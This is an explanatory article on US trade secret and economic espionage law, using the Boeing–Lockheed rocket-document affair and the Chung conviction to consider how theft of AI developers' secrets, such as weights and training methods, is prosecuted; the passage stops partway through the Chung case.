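# Engineers who take proprietary knowledge to rivals or foreign states: what the Boeing and Chung cases mean for AI developers

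## Trade secret law and what AI engineers know

Engineers who change jobs take what they have learned with them, and some take documents too. US law protects an employer's confidential technical and business information as trade secrets. An engineer who takes it can face a lawsuit, federal prosecution or both, and the penalties are higher if the engineer meant to help a foreign government.

In one aerospace case, a Lockheed engineer's documents reached Boeing while the two companies were competing to build rockets for the US Air Force. In another, a federal judge convicted Dongfan "Greg" Chung, a Boeing engineer, of keeping trade secrets at home to benefit China. AI developers, the companies that build large AI models or the computing systems that train them, now have cases of their own. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets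 for China's benefit. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August the trial judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the conviction for theft. The law is largely the same for both industries, but AI engineers know different things from aerospace engineers, which may limit how far the aerospace cases are a guide to the AI ones.

### What makes information a trade secret

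The main federal statute is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Its definition of a trade secret, as published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, covers all kinds of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information, "whether tangible or intangible", however it is stored. The definition also sets conditions, which Judge Susan Graber (2011), in *United States v. Chung*, separated into three elements that prosecutors must prove: the information is actually secret, its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has independent economic value because it is secret.

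In 2016 Congress changed the test for whether information is actually secret. Under the original wording, information was not secret if "the public" generally knew it or could readily find it out, and appeals courts disagreed about whether that meant people in general or people in the trade. Information now fails the test if it is generally known to, or could readily be found out by, people who could profit from disclosing or using it. This test is harder for an AI developer to meet, because a training technique that most people wouldn't understand is still not secret if researchers at rival companies generally know it.

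However, a company can publish part of a technology and still keep trade secret protection for the rest. Walter Liew, a California businessman, sold Chinese state-owned companies DuPont's process for making a white pigment, and argued on appeal for a narrower reading of "trade secret". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected the argument. According to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017), the court accepted that some information about the process might be public but still treated its "minute details and data" as secret. By the same reasoning, a developer that has published a paper on a model's design could still protect the settings that made the design work.

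Graber's examples of reasonable measures include guards, locked rooms, confidentiality agreements, labels on documents and access on a need-to-know basis. She contrasted them with an earlier case in which a company's job manuals did not qualify as trade secrets because employees could take them home and nobody had told them that the contents were secret. Security does not have to be perfect. In Liew's case, the court refused to make prosecutors prove that DuPont's technology had never leaked.

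To assess a trade secret's value, courts look mainly at the competitive advantage the owner gains from secrecy, and some also consider what the information cost to develop. The value may be "actual or potential", so a method not yet used in any product can qualify.

### The two federal crimes

The Act contains two offences. Economic espionage, under section 1831, covers thefts meant to benefit a foreign state. Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832, is the commercial offence and needs no foreign link. General federal law sets the fine for an individual under section 1832, which *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (Doyle, 2014) gives as $250,000. The other figures below come from the Act.

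| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended benefit | The defendant intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | The defendant intends to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner |
| Harm to the owner | No requirement | The defendant intends or knows that the offence will injure the owner |
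| Link to commerce | No requirement | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Maximum fine, individual | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Maximum fine, organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater |

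These maximums apply to each count, and prosecutors usually bring several. Older documents give lower figures. Graber's opinion, for example, quotes a $500,000 fine for economic espionage, which Congress raised tenfold in 2013. For an AI company, the multiple of the secret's value could be far larger than the fixed sums, because that value includes the research and design costs the company avoided by obtaining it. If a stolen method saved the company $100 million in research, the maximum fine would be $300 million or more.

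Section 1831 is less demanding than section 1832 in some respects. The benefit to the foreign state need not be economic, and prosecutors need not show that the defendant expected to hurt the employer. But they must connect the theft to a foreign government, and a company does not meet that test merely by being foreign. The Act defines a foreign instrumentality as a body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy, servant, delegate or representative of such a government. An engineer who takes files to a privately run start-up in Shanghai may well have committed theft under section 1832, but espionage under section 1831 requires evidence that the engineer intended the theft to benefit the Chinese state or knew that it would.

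Both sections cover the same conduct, which includes much more than copying. Receiving, buying or possessing a secret is a crime if the person knows that someone took it without authorisation. Attempting any of these acts is also a crime, as is conspiring to commit them once one conspirator does something to advance the plan. Prosecutors therefore need not prove that a secret reached a competitor or a foreign government. Chung's convictions for economic espionage rested on possession. Graber held that a defendant's intent alone can establish liability under section 1831, without evidence that a foreign government was directing the defendant at the time.

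The Act applies to US citizens and permanent residents even when they act abroad, and to anyone else who commits part of the offence inside the United States. One exception is important for AI researchers who are worried about an employer's conduct. A person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, is immune from criminal and civil liability. The immunity does not cover publishing the secret or breaking into systems to obtain it.

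### Lawsuits, and why California is different

Until 2016, a company that wanted to sue over a stolen trade secret generally relied on state law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, passed that year, allowed companies to sue under federal law as well. The owner must show misappropriation, which means acquiring, disclosing or using a secret by improper means or without permission. Improper means include theft, bribery, espionage and inducing someone to disclose a secret they are bound to keep. It is lawful to work out the secret independently or to reverse engineer a product.

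A civil claim is easier to prove than a crime. The owner only has to show that misappropriation is more likely than not, and it can be enough that the defendant had reason to know the secret was improperly obtained. An owner who wins can recover its own losses plus any further gain the defendant made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may award up to twice that amount in additional damages, plus legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of property without first notifying the other side. A hearing must follow within a week unless the people affected agree to another date. Owners have three years to sue from the day they discovered the misappropriation, or should have.

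Courts can also issue injunctions forbidding the use of a secret, but Congress barred them from stopping a person from taking a job. Any conditions a judge places on the new job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows". The injunction also may not conflict with a state law against restraints on lawful work.

California has the best-known law of that kind. It treats agreements not to compete with a former employer as void, with a few narrow exceptions. Nixon Peabody's *California strengthens its ban on non-compete agreements* (2023) concludes that the exceptions probably do not apply to most employees who own no part of the company. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) explains that most states will enforce such agreements if their length and geographical reach are reasonable.

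Two laws that took effect in January 2024 strengthened California's ban on non-competes. Courts must now read the ban broadly and strike down an employment non-compete "no matter how narrowly tailored" it is. An employer commits a civil violation merely by signing one, and the employee can sue. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5* shows that the ban also extends to contracts signed outside California, including those of people who worked outside the state. It is uncertain how far that extension reaches. According to Fisher Phillips' *One Year of California's New Non-Compete Law*, no California appeals court had ruled on it a year after it took effect, and employers had only a handful of federal decisions to guide them.

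So a researcher can leave one San Francisco AI developer on Friday and join its closest rival on Monday, and the old employer cannot use a non-compete to prevent it. Confidentiality agreements are still enforceable because they restrict what people disclose, not where they work. The old employer has to rely on those agreements and on trade secret law, which requires it to identify particular secrets.

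### The forms that AI knowledge takes

*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) lists proprietary code, model architectures, training data, optimisation methods and deployment strategies as possible trade secrets. The list is sensible, but it leaves out how each item could be taken. Some of this knowledge exists only as large files, while some is short enough to fit on an index card.

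Model weights are the clearest example of proprietary information stored in a large file. They are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large model, and together they are the finished product. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) names weights and research ideas as the main sensitive information in AI, and points out that anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its developer's oversight. Nobody could memorise that many numbers, so a thief has to copy them, and copying on that scale can leave traces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

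Source code and the designs of chips and data centres also travel as files, and these are what Ding took. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes more than two thousand pages about the custom chips Google uses to train its models, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. An aerospace investigator would recognise this kind of case, since it involves engineering documents that somebody moved to a place where they did not belong.

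Training methods are harder to pin down. A developer has to choose which kinds of text, code and other data to train on, in what proportions and in what order (the data mixture), along with hundreds of settings for the training run. These choices are all recorded in files, but the part that matters may be very short. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Amodei has an interest in making the secrets sound valuable, and the figure is round, but it is hard to dispute that such secrets can be that short. An engineer who wrote those few lines can write them again at another company without having copied anything.

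What engineers learn from failed experiments can also exist both in files and in memory. The logs are often enormous, but the lesson may fit in one sentence, such as that an approach looked promising on small models and failed on large ones. A competitor who learns this can save months of work and a great deal of computing time. The Act's definition does not exclude knowledge of what does not work, and the work and computing time a rival avoids are a fair measure of that knowledge's value.

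Engineers also have know-how that nobody has written down, such as a sense of when a training run is about to go wrong or which of many plausible ideas deserves the computing budget. They take this knowledge with them whenever they leave. Much of it is general skill, which they may lawfully use in any later job, but the boundary between general skill and trade secrets is often hard to draw.

Trade secret law still protects a secret that someone carries away in memory. The definition covers intangible information, and the prohibited acts include communicating a secret as well as downloading it. But taking a secret this way is harder to prove. A download may leave a server log entry with a date and a user name, whereas a remembered method shows up only in the new employer's results, if at all, and there it looks much like an independent discovery.

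Security spending does not obviously follow this distinction. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and a workshop with specialists from industry, government and civil society. Its ten most important priorities include tamper-resistant hardware to hold model weights, and computing methods that protect weights, code and data while in use. These measures make files harder to steal but don't address what engineers remember. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that developers increasingly leave their algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons, and that protecting these insights from theft is probably more neglected than protecting weights.

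### Two meanings of "precedent"

Of the two aerospace cases, only Chung's set a precedent in the legal sense, a ruling that later courts must follow. His appeal produced a published opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the first in which that court interpreted the Act's definition of a trade secret. The opinion binds the federal trial courts in California, including the San Francisco court that tried Ding, and many AI developers have their headquarters in the state. Federal courts in other circuits may find it persuasive but are free to disagree.

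The opinion binds trial judges in the Ninth Circuit on the three elements, subject to Congress's later change of wording, and on the rule that possession with the required intent is enough for economic espionage. The appeals court read the record in the light most favourable to the prosecution and decided only that a rational judge or jury could have convicted Chung. It did not hold that any engineer with a similar record must be guilty. A trial judge considering a post-verdict acquittal, a ruling that the evidence could not support the jury's verdict, applies the same test to different facts and may reach a different result.

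The Boeing–Lockheed matter ended for Boeing in a settlement, which binds only the parties who signed it, so no judge hearing an AI case has to follow it. Officials and company lawyers can still use it as an example when they consider what the government might do to a company that ends up with a rival's documents.

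## The Boeing–Lockheed case: rocket documents taken to a competitor

In 1995 the US Air Force began the Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle (EELV) programme, a competition for cheaper rockets to carry its satellites. It paid four companies $30 million each to work on cutting costs. In December 1996 it kept Lockheed Martin and McDonnell Douglas and dropped the other two, including Boeing. Boeing got back in by buying McDonnell Douglas in August 1997. When the finalists bid for launches in 1998, Boeing had thousands of pages of Lockheed's documents.

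*Lockheed Martin Corp. v. Boeing Co* (Antoon, 2004) gives the fullest account of how the documents reached Boeing, and *Lockheed Martin Corp. v. Boeing Company* (Antoon, 2005) adds to it. Both opinions deal with attempts to have some of Lockheed's claims thrown out early in its later lawsuit in a Florida federal court. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Lockheed later agreed to drop the suit, so much of the detail about who gave what to whom is still Lockheed's version.

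### Branch's move from Lockheed to Boeing

Kenneth Branch had worked on Atlas rockets at Cape Canaveral since 1989, first for General Dynamics and then for Lockheed, which took over the business. Lockheed based its EELV design on the Atlas II, so it brought Branch to Denver to help with the proposal. He worked there from October 1995 to August 1996, mainly on cost data and on shortening the time a rocket spends at the launch site. When he went home to Florida, he found that Lockheed had eliminated his job.

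That same month, according to Lockheed, Branch went to Huntington Beach, California, for a job interview with William Erskine and Tom Alexiou, who were working on the rival bid. That bid belonged to McDonnell Douglas at the time, though the court opinions mostly call the company Boeing. Branch showed Erskine a presentation, marked as Lockheed's property, on how Lockheed planned to speed up its launch preparations. Alexiou asked about the engines and performance of Lockheed's rocket. Branch explained Lockheed's plan for cutting costs and gave the two men other documents.

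At least two more meetings followed while Branch was still on Lockheed's payroll. In January 1997, a few weeks after the Air Force chose its finalists, the Huntington Beach team offered him a job. He started on 28 January, the day before his employment at Lockheed ended.

Erskine later explained the timing to a colleague. He said that Branch had offered him the entire Lockheed proposal, and that he had promised Branch a job in return if the company survived the cut. When the colleague suggested that this was unethical, Erskine replied that he had been hired to win and would do whatever it took.

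Boeing kept Branch close to the bid. Managers introduced him to a vice-president as someone who knew the details of Lockheed's programme. His office was in Florida, but Lockheed counted forty-three trips to Huntington Beach. He rose to lead a group of sixty people. He also spent time with Larry Satchell, who ran a group called the "Capture Team". The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Boeing manager charged in trade secrets case* (2004) describes the group's task as acquiring intelligence on Lockheed's proposal, including technical and cost data. Companies may lawfully study their competitors, but prosecutors alleged that Satchell's group worked from Lockheed's own confidential figures.

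Branch may not have been the only source. Lockheed also alleged that Boeing sought information by hiring Allen Cantu, an engineering firm that had overseen one of Lockheed's launch pads, and that the firm supplied material from August 1996 to June 1998.

Official accounts conflict on whether Branch still worked for Lockheed when he passed the documents. The U.S. Attorney's Office described him as working on Lockheed's programme while he travelled to Huntington Beach between early 1997 and April 1998. That is almost certainly a mistake about his employer, since Antoon gives exact dates for his resignation and his start at Boeing. Lockheed's amended complaint, as Antoon summarised it, alleges that Branch began supplying information in August 1996, while still a Lockheed employee, and provided more after he changed jobs. The earlier period matters most for judging the hiring company because,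 if Lockheed was right, members of the rival team were receiving documents from a serving Lockheed employee for months before they hired him.

### What a rival's costs are worth

Lockheed Martin (2003) described the material as "extremely sensitive and detailed cost and technical data". One box held specific cost estimates, pricing strategies, labour plans and cost-cutting measures. Other papers included a detailed plan for launch operations and an internal strategic plan with more cost estimates.

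Technical papers of this kind can save a competitor development work, and Lockheed claimed that Boeing used them to direct its efforts towards technology it lacked. The cost papers were more immediately useful, because the Air Force asked each company for firm, fixed prices and neither was supposed to know the other's. A bidder in that position has to guess, and risks losing the work by asking too much or giving up profit by asking too little.

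Suppose a launch costs a company $60 million to provide, and its rival's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $70 million and $100 million. The company's best bid is $80 million, which wins two times in three and earns about $13 million on average. If the company knew the rival's price in advance, it could bid just below it, win every time, and earn about $25 million on average.

Cost estimates are less useful than the price, because the bidder still has to guess the rival's profit, but they narrow the range considerably. Making such estimates was Matthew Jew's job at Boeing. He was a parametrician, someone who estimates a system's cost from its main characteristics. Jew told investigators that Satchell came to him in March 1997 with data for projecting Lockheed's costs, and brought him such data about a dozen times in all.

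In November 1997 the Air Force dropped its plan to choose a single winner. Instead it gave each finalist $500 million for development and divided the first launches according to which company offered better value. On 16 October 1998 it awarded Boeing 19 of the first 28 launches and Lockheed nine. The competition was worth $1.88 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Boeing official charged with stealing documents*. The Air Force rated the two proposals technically equal but found that Boeing's had a lower price and, in several categories, lower risk. Lockheed's papers could have helped Boeing on risk as well as price, since Erskine reportedly said they had helped Boeing explain the weaknesses in Lockheed's proposal to the Air Force.

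### Four years from the first report to enforcement

Kimberly Tran, a Boeing software engineer, was the first to report Branch. She told her supervisors that she had seen him at Huntington Beach with a binder of Lockheed's proprietary material. Alexiou, who had interviewed Branch, told her she should have come to him instead. He maintained that Boeing had investigated and cleared Branch, but Boeing later admitted it had no record of an investigation.

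In June 1999 Erskine told his story about the job offer to Steve Griffin, another Boeing engineer. Griffin reported it to Boeing's human resources department and to a launch site manager. His wife, Bridget Griffin, an engineer at Lockheed, made a similar report to a Lockheed ethics officer. The two companies received these warnings within weeks of each other, eight months after the Air Force had awarded the launches.

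A Boeing lawyer interviewed Branch, who produced a stack of documents from his office and admitted they were Lockheed's. Investigators later reported that the material recovered that June from Branch's and Erskine's work spaces came to 141 documents and more than 3,800 pages. Boeing fired both men in August. It also told Lockheed and the Air Force that it had found some documents, but the number it reported kept changing, as Antoon described.

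| Date | What Boeing told or gave Lockheed |
|---|---|
| June 1999 | It had found two documents, and nothing indicated that anyone on the bid team had seen them |
| November 1999 | It had found fifteen more, none of which the bid team had seen; fourteen turned out to be proprietary |
| March 2002 | It had now sent everything, and apologised for a "series of errors" |
| April–May 2002 | It had about two boxes, and had provided every document it knew of |
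| April 2003 | It had ten more boxes; within days it handed over nineteen documents and then eleven boxes |
| May 2003 | It handed over four more boxes |
| June 2003 | It handed over two emails with attachments and another 1,850 pages, and said it had found still more |

Neither Lockheed nor the government did much in 1999. *Statement of Deputy Attorney General Paul J. McNulty*, given to a Senate committee in August 2006, says this was because Boeing had identified "only a few relatively insignificant documents". Lockheed said it had relied on Boeing's assurances. Lockheed had a report from its own employee by then, but only Boeing could search Boeing's offices.

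The truth began to come out because Branch and Erskine sued Boeing for wrongful dismissal. Boeing needed to prove their misconduct, and its lawyers told Lockheed they planned to file a box of Lockheed papers as evidence. Lockheed asked the court to let it see the filings, but Boeing objected and the court refused. According to SpaceWar, the court dismissed the two men's suit in 2002. McNulty testified that Lockheed discovered the additional documents in November 2001, during litigation between Lockheed and Boeing. The court's more detailed account suggests the discovery arose from the dismissal suit, to which Lockheed was not a party.

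Lockheed alleged that Boeing had deliberately understated how many documents it had, to protect its launch contracts. In a letter of March 2002, Boeing blamed errors. Some of what Lockheed alleged is hard to explain as carelessness, though it concerns the conduct of individuals. Jew told investigators that in 1999 Satchell called the data he had supplied "tainted", said he had destroyed his own copies, and asked Jew to destroy the rest. Jew did so but later found an electronic copy on his computer. There was never a verdict on the allegation that senior lawyers or executives knew they were giving Lockheed false figures.

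The case moved faster after Lockheed complained to the Air Force and the Justice Department. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles opened an inquiry in September 2002 and later extended it to NASA launch contracts and a missile defence project, the Exoatmospheric Kill Vehicle. A grand jury indicted Branch and Erskine on 17 July 2003, about four years after Griffin's report and nearly seven after the alleged meeting in Huntington Beach.

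### How many pages Boeing had

The published page counts run from a few thousand to more than 37,000, mainly because they measure different things. The 3,800 pages came from two men's work spaces in June 1999. The Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006) alleges that Boeing obtained more than 22,000 pages before the October 1998 award. A news round-up, *1b in boeing contracts yanked for theft* (2003), gives about 25,000 for the bidding period, probably an earlier estimate of the same thing. The highest figure, 37,173, is the number of pages Boeing had returned by the time Lockheed sued on 10 June 2003.

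The government's figure is the best measure of what Boeing had during the competition, and Lockheed's is the best measure of what Boeing eventually returned, but neither is a count of trade secrets. The Department of Justice said only that "certain" of the 22,000 pages held confidential information about Lockheed's EELV programme. When Boeing's lawyer admitted to ten more boxes in April 2003, he thought three or four might contain proprietary material.

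Air Force officials told investigators that more than two dozen of the documents had a moderate or high chance of affecting the bidding, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. The officials said they would have suspended the competition immediately if they had known that Boeing had even one of those documents.

### The Air Force's penalties

On 24 July 2003, a week after the indictment, the U.S. Air Force announced that Boeing had committed serious violations of federal law. According to *AF announces Boeing inquiry results* (2003), the Air Force suspended three Boeing business units, as well as Branch, Erskine and Satchell personally, temporarily barring them from new government contracts. It cut Boeing's launches from the 1998 award from 19 to 12 and raised Lockheed's from seven to 14. Lockheed had originally won nine. The Air Force also disqualified Boeing from three launches in the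 next round and planned to give them to Lockheed, which received permission to develop a launch site in California.

Peter Teets, the Air Force undersecretary, valued the seven transferred launches at about $1 billion. The suspension lasted 20 months, a record at the time. It covered only Boeing's rocket business, so the rest of the company could still win military work. By March 2005 Boeing had agreed with the Air Force to outside monitoring of its ethics programme.

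These penalties did not depend on a criminal conviction or on the outcome of Lockheed's lawsuit. The Air Force acted as a customer choosing a supplier, based on its own review. But moving the launches was expensive for the Air Force too. Both companies had set their 1998 prices expecting to spread their costs over many commercial launches. That market had not appeared by 2003, and the reallocated launches cost more than the original ones.

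A week after the penalties, Boeing (2003) acknowledged improper conduct by "a few of its employees" but disagreed with some of the Air Force's findings. It also asked the Florida court to dismiss nine of Lockheed's 23 counts, those alleging racketeering and antitrust violations. Judge Antoon dismissed the racketeering counts in 2004. Lockheed rewrote them, and in 2005 he again dismissed those against Boeing because Lockheed had not properly described the kind of joint enterprise that racketeering law requires. He let some of the counts against Satchell proceed.

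Lockheed then agreed to drop its suit as part of a deal to combine the two companies' military rocket businesses in a joint venture, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing to Pay Fine of $615 Million*.

### The $615 million settlement

Boeing settled with the government on 30 June 2006. It paid $565 million to resolve civil claims and a $50 million penalty under a separate agreement with prosecutors. McNulty called the total the largest the department had ever obtained from a defence contractor.

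The $615 million Boeing paid covered both the Lockheed documents and a separate scandal involving Darleen Druyun, the Air Force's top career procurement official. In 2000, Boeing hired Druyun's daughter and future son-in-law at her request. Two years later Boeing's chief financial officer, Michael Sears, recruited Druyun while she was overseeing negotiations for a $23 billion lease of Boeing tanker aircraft. Druyun and Sears pleaded guilty to conflict-of-interest offences. She served nine months in prison and he served four.

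Even the part of the settlement that concerned competitors' documents covered much more than the 1998 award. The U.S. Attorney's Offices' *Agreement* covers EELV, an earlier Air Force rocket programme going back to 1992, the missile defence project and NASA's launches. NASA had given Boeing 19 missions without a competition. The government alleged that Boeing had obtained them partly through Lockheed's information, some of which it had received in other ways, and had then overcharged.

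The government published no breakdown of the civil payment. McNulty said that the parties to such a settlement may agree on a total without agreeing what each part of the case is worth. He also said that Druyun's admissions were not enough to establish any specific loss. This is only weak evidence that most of the money was for the rockets, because several of the government's claims did not depend on its losses. Under the False Claims Act, for example, it could seek three times its damages plus a penalty for each false claim. Other remedies would have let it take Boeing's profits or cancel its contracts. Cancellation was impractical because the Air Force needed the rockets and expected Boeing to go on launching them until at least 2020.

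In return for the money, prosecutors agreed not to charge Boeing over either matter. McNulty said their reasons included Boeing's cooperation, its dismissal of the wrongdoers and its improvements to its compliance programme. He called the cooperation "timely and voluntary" only in the Druyun matter, which is consistent with how Boeing handled the boxes of Lockheed documents.

Boeing accepted responsibility for its employees' conduct and took on several duties for two years. It had to:

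- cooperate with investigators and certify twice a year that it was complying
- train employees each year, as their jobs required, on protecting other companies' secrets
- keep an anonymous line for reporting misconduct, where the law allowed
- forbid retaliation against people who reported it

The Los Angeles Times' *Jury Finds Boeing Did Not Retaliate* describes an earlier, separate retaliation claim against Boeing. Krishnan Raghavan, a scientist at Boeing's satellite business, reported that a colleague who had come from Lockheed had nearly 9,000 pages of Lockheed documents. Boeing eventually fired the colleague, but it laid Raghavan off about a year after the report. The jury found that the layoff was not retaliation.

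Under the agreement, a crime by an employee below executive rank did not count as a breach, and neither did one that Boeing properly reported. If prosecutors did find a breach, they could only charge Boeing over the Druyun matter or seek a further penalty of up to $10 million. They could not charge the company over Lockheed's documents, so its criminal exposure for the rocket case effectively ended when the agreement took effect. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that Boeing could easily afford the $615 million, about 15% of its annual cash flow.

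### Whether the documents changed the result

Nobody seriously disputed that Boeing had Lockheed's documents. McNulty told the senators that the two sides had never agreed on whether the documents helped Boeing win. They disputed whether the documents gave Boeing an unfair advantage or were "dated and irrelevant", whether people who had never seen them had prepared Boeing's final bid independently, and whether that would be a defence.

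The argument about dates is partly convincing. Branch left Lockheed's proposal team in August 1996, nearly two years before the companies submitted their bids in July 1998. By then the Air Force had abandoned its plan to pick a single winner, so both companies had to reconsider their prices. But Antoon noted that information from the earlier phases remained relevant to the final award, and Lockheed alleged that Boeing was still receiving new material in the months before the award. The Air Force's own ratings also support Lockheed, although they measure what a competitor could have done with the documents rather than what Boeing did with them.

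Jew is the most important witness on independence. He said that he had turned Lockheed's data into cost comparisons and given them to Satchell, whom the Air Force identified as a member of the proposal team. His credibility is in doubt, however, because Lockheed alleged that in a sworn declaration, which Boeing gave the Air Force in June 2003, he had denied making any such assessments. Less than a year later he told investigators that he had made them. The file on his computer supports the later version, but it does not show whether the people who set Boeing's final price relied on his work, a question that a trial might have answered.

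The two sides also disagreed about what caused the extra cost of moving the launches. The government blamed Boeing's conduct. The alternative explanation was Lockheed's poor bidding strategy and the collapse of the commercial market. The settlement left all of these questions open because the department does not require a company to admit wrongdoing in a civil settlement.

### The charges against the three men

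The agreement protected only the company, so prosecutors could still charge individuals. They charged Branch and Erskine with conspiring to conceal and possess trade secrets, according to the Department of Defense's *Theft Trade Secrets Investigation Leads to Indictment* (2003). This falls under section 1832, the commercial offence. Both men pleaded not guilty in August 2003. In May 2004 prosecutors charged Satchell with conspiring to steal trade secrets, conspiring to violate the law on fair procurement, and obstructing justice. The charges carried a combined maximum of 25 years.

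The trial of Branch and Erskine was postponed from October 2004 to June 2006, and then to late 2006. They were still awaiting trial when McNulty testified in August 2006, seven years after Boeing had dismissed them. He did not mention Satchell. It is unclear how any of the three prosecutions ended, so the case should not be cited as an example of an engineer being convicted of taking a competitor's secrets.

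## The Chung case: aerospace documents kept for China

In the other aerospace case, Boeing was the victim. Dongfan "Greg" Chung, who worked at the company's Huntington Beach plant, kept more than 300,000 pages of technical documents at his home in Orange, California, most of them in binders under the house. Some of the documents described the Delta IV, the rocket Boeing had entered in the EELV competition. Unlike Branch, Chung did not take the papers to a competitor. He left Boeing in 2002 and returned the next year as a contractor. In 2009 a federal judge convicted him of economic espionage after the first US trial on that charge.

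Chung, born in China in 1936, joined Boeing in 1964 and became a US citizen in 1972. Judge Cormac Carney of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described his career in the trial decision, *U.S. v. Chung* (2009). Chung worked on the Chinook helicopter at Boeing, then on the F-15 fighter at McDonnell Douglas, then returned to Boeing to work on the B-52 bomber. In 1973 he moved to Rockwell, where he mostly analysed stresses on the front of the space shuttle's body. He became a Boeing employee again in 1996, when Boeing bought Rockwell's space division. He held a "secret" security clearance until 2002. That year Boeing moved part of its shuttle work to Houston. Carney found that Chung declined to move and that Boeing laid him off, though Judge Graber wrote in the appeal opinion that he retired. Boeing brought him back to help study the loss of the shuttle Columbia in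 February 2003.

### How agents found the documents

The FBI found Chung through Chi Mak, an engineer at a naval defence contractor who was passing naval technology to China. Agents searched Mak's home in October 2005 and found Chung's contact details in several address books. When they interviewed Chung the following April, he said he had met Mak in 1992 through a mutual friend, a "Mr. Gu", whom he described as an exchange scholar. The friend was Gu Weihao, an official in China's aviation ministry. Chung's journals also record four social visits with Mak in 1990.

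In June 2006 agents searched Mak's home again and found a letter that Gu Weihao had written to Chung in May 1987. Gu asked for information about aircraft and the space shuttle, thanked Chung for earlier help and suggested that Chung pass material through Mak, a channel "much safer than others". Gu also proposed cover stories for a trip to China, such as having an art academy invite Chung's wife so that Chung could travel as her companion. The agents also found a list of requests for aviation technology. It had no addressee, but the FBI suspected that it was meant for Chung because Mak had no access to such technology.

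Agents then began watching Chung's house and searching his rubbish. Between 4 August and 1 September 2006 they recovered more than 1,000 pages of Boeing documents, which Chung had hidden between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers. He later told the agents he had not wanted NASA papers blowing around the tip. He had noted in his journals that he got rid of old newspapers 27 times since November 2004. If he was hiding documents in those newspapers too, he started almost a year before the first search of Mak's home, so he was not simply reacting to the investigation.

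On 11 September agents interviewed Chung again and searched his house with his consent. About 250,000 of the pages were in an unfinished storage space under the house. The papers covered the shuttle, the space station and the Delta IV, as well as the F-15, the B-52 and the Chinook, three aircraft he had worked on earlier in his career. Agents also found letters, journals and lists of technical questions from China. Some shuttle specifications were hidden in newspapers under the stairs, and others were in the fireplace. Boeing ended Chung's contract that day.

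### Why prosecutors charged possession

A grand jury indicted Chung on 6 February 2008. Prosecutors had five years to bring charges of this kind, so they could charge him only for what he had done since 6 February 2003. Most of his known dealings with Chinese officials took place before then.

However, Chung still had the papers when agents searched his house in 2006. Prosecutors charged him with possession, so they did not have to prove when he had taken each document home or whether he had ever sent it anywhere. They still had to prove that he held the documents during those five years intending to benefit China. Carney also required proof that Chung knew the information was a trade secret.

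Prosecutors based each espionage count on a single document. The Department of Justice announced eight espionage counts in 2008, some about the C-17 military transport aircraft. According to NBC News' *First economic espionage trial in U.S. begins*, Carney dismissed the C-17 charges at the government's request a week before the trial. That left six documents, four about a space shuttle antenna and two about the Delta IV. Chung had asked Carney to dismiss the espionage and conspiracy charges, arguing that the Act was too vague to apply to him. Carney refused in *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Counts 1 Through 9*.

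Chung gave up his right to a jury, so Carney, who had sentenced Mak to about 24 years in prison, decided the case alone. The trial opened on 2 June 2009 and took ten days. The Associated Press' *Engineer tried in spying case* (2009) reported the opening statements. Thomas Bienert, Chung's lawyer, called him a "pack rat" and showed photographs of a house with papers on every surface and even in the bathtub. He said there would be no evidence that Chung had transferred anything to China, much less a trade secret. Prosecutor Greg Staples argued that details as dull as how to solder metal for space flight made a spacecraft work.

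### Old letters and a five-year limit

The evidence of Chung's contacts with China was strongest for the 1980s. In 1979 he wrote to a Professor Gu at the Harbin Institute of Technology (no known relation to Gu Weihao). He said he had sent graduate course materials, a book and some magazine articles, and wanted to contribute to China's "Four Modernizations", its programme for developing agriculture, industry, defence and science.

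His 1985 letters are more damaging. Chen Qinan, a manager at a Chinese state aviation trading company, asked what Chung could provide about the structural design of aircraft and armed helicopters and how long they last before metal fatigue sets in. Chung also offered information about the space shuttle, although he wrote that it was "classified as secret". That July he visited an aircraft factory in Nanchang, where officials gave him a list of technical questions, and he later sent answers to those he couldn't answer there. He also sent 27 manuals and attached a list of 24 from Rockwell's B-1 bomber division. The Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Convicted of Economic Espionage* (2009) adds that Rockwell had forbidden disclosure of the B-1 manuals to anyone but selected federal agencies.

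Gu Weihao made his last known request in 1988 and wrote in 1992 that he had retired. Chung kept in touch with him, but the surviving letters from those years are only about personal matters. In April 2001, Chung gave presentations in China on the shuttle.

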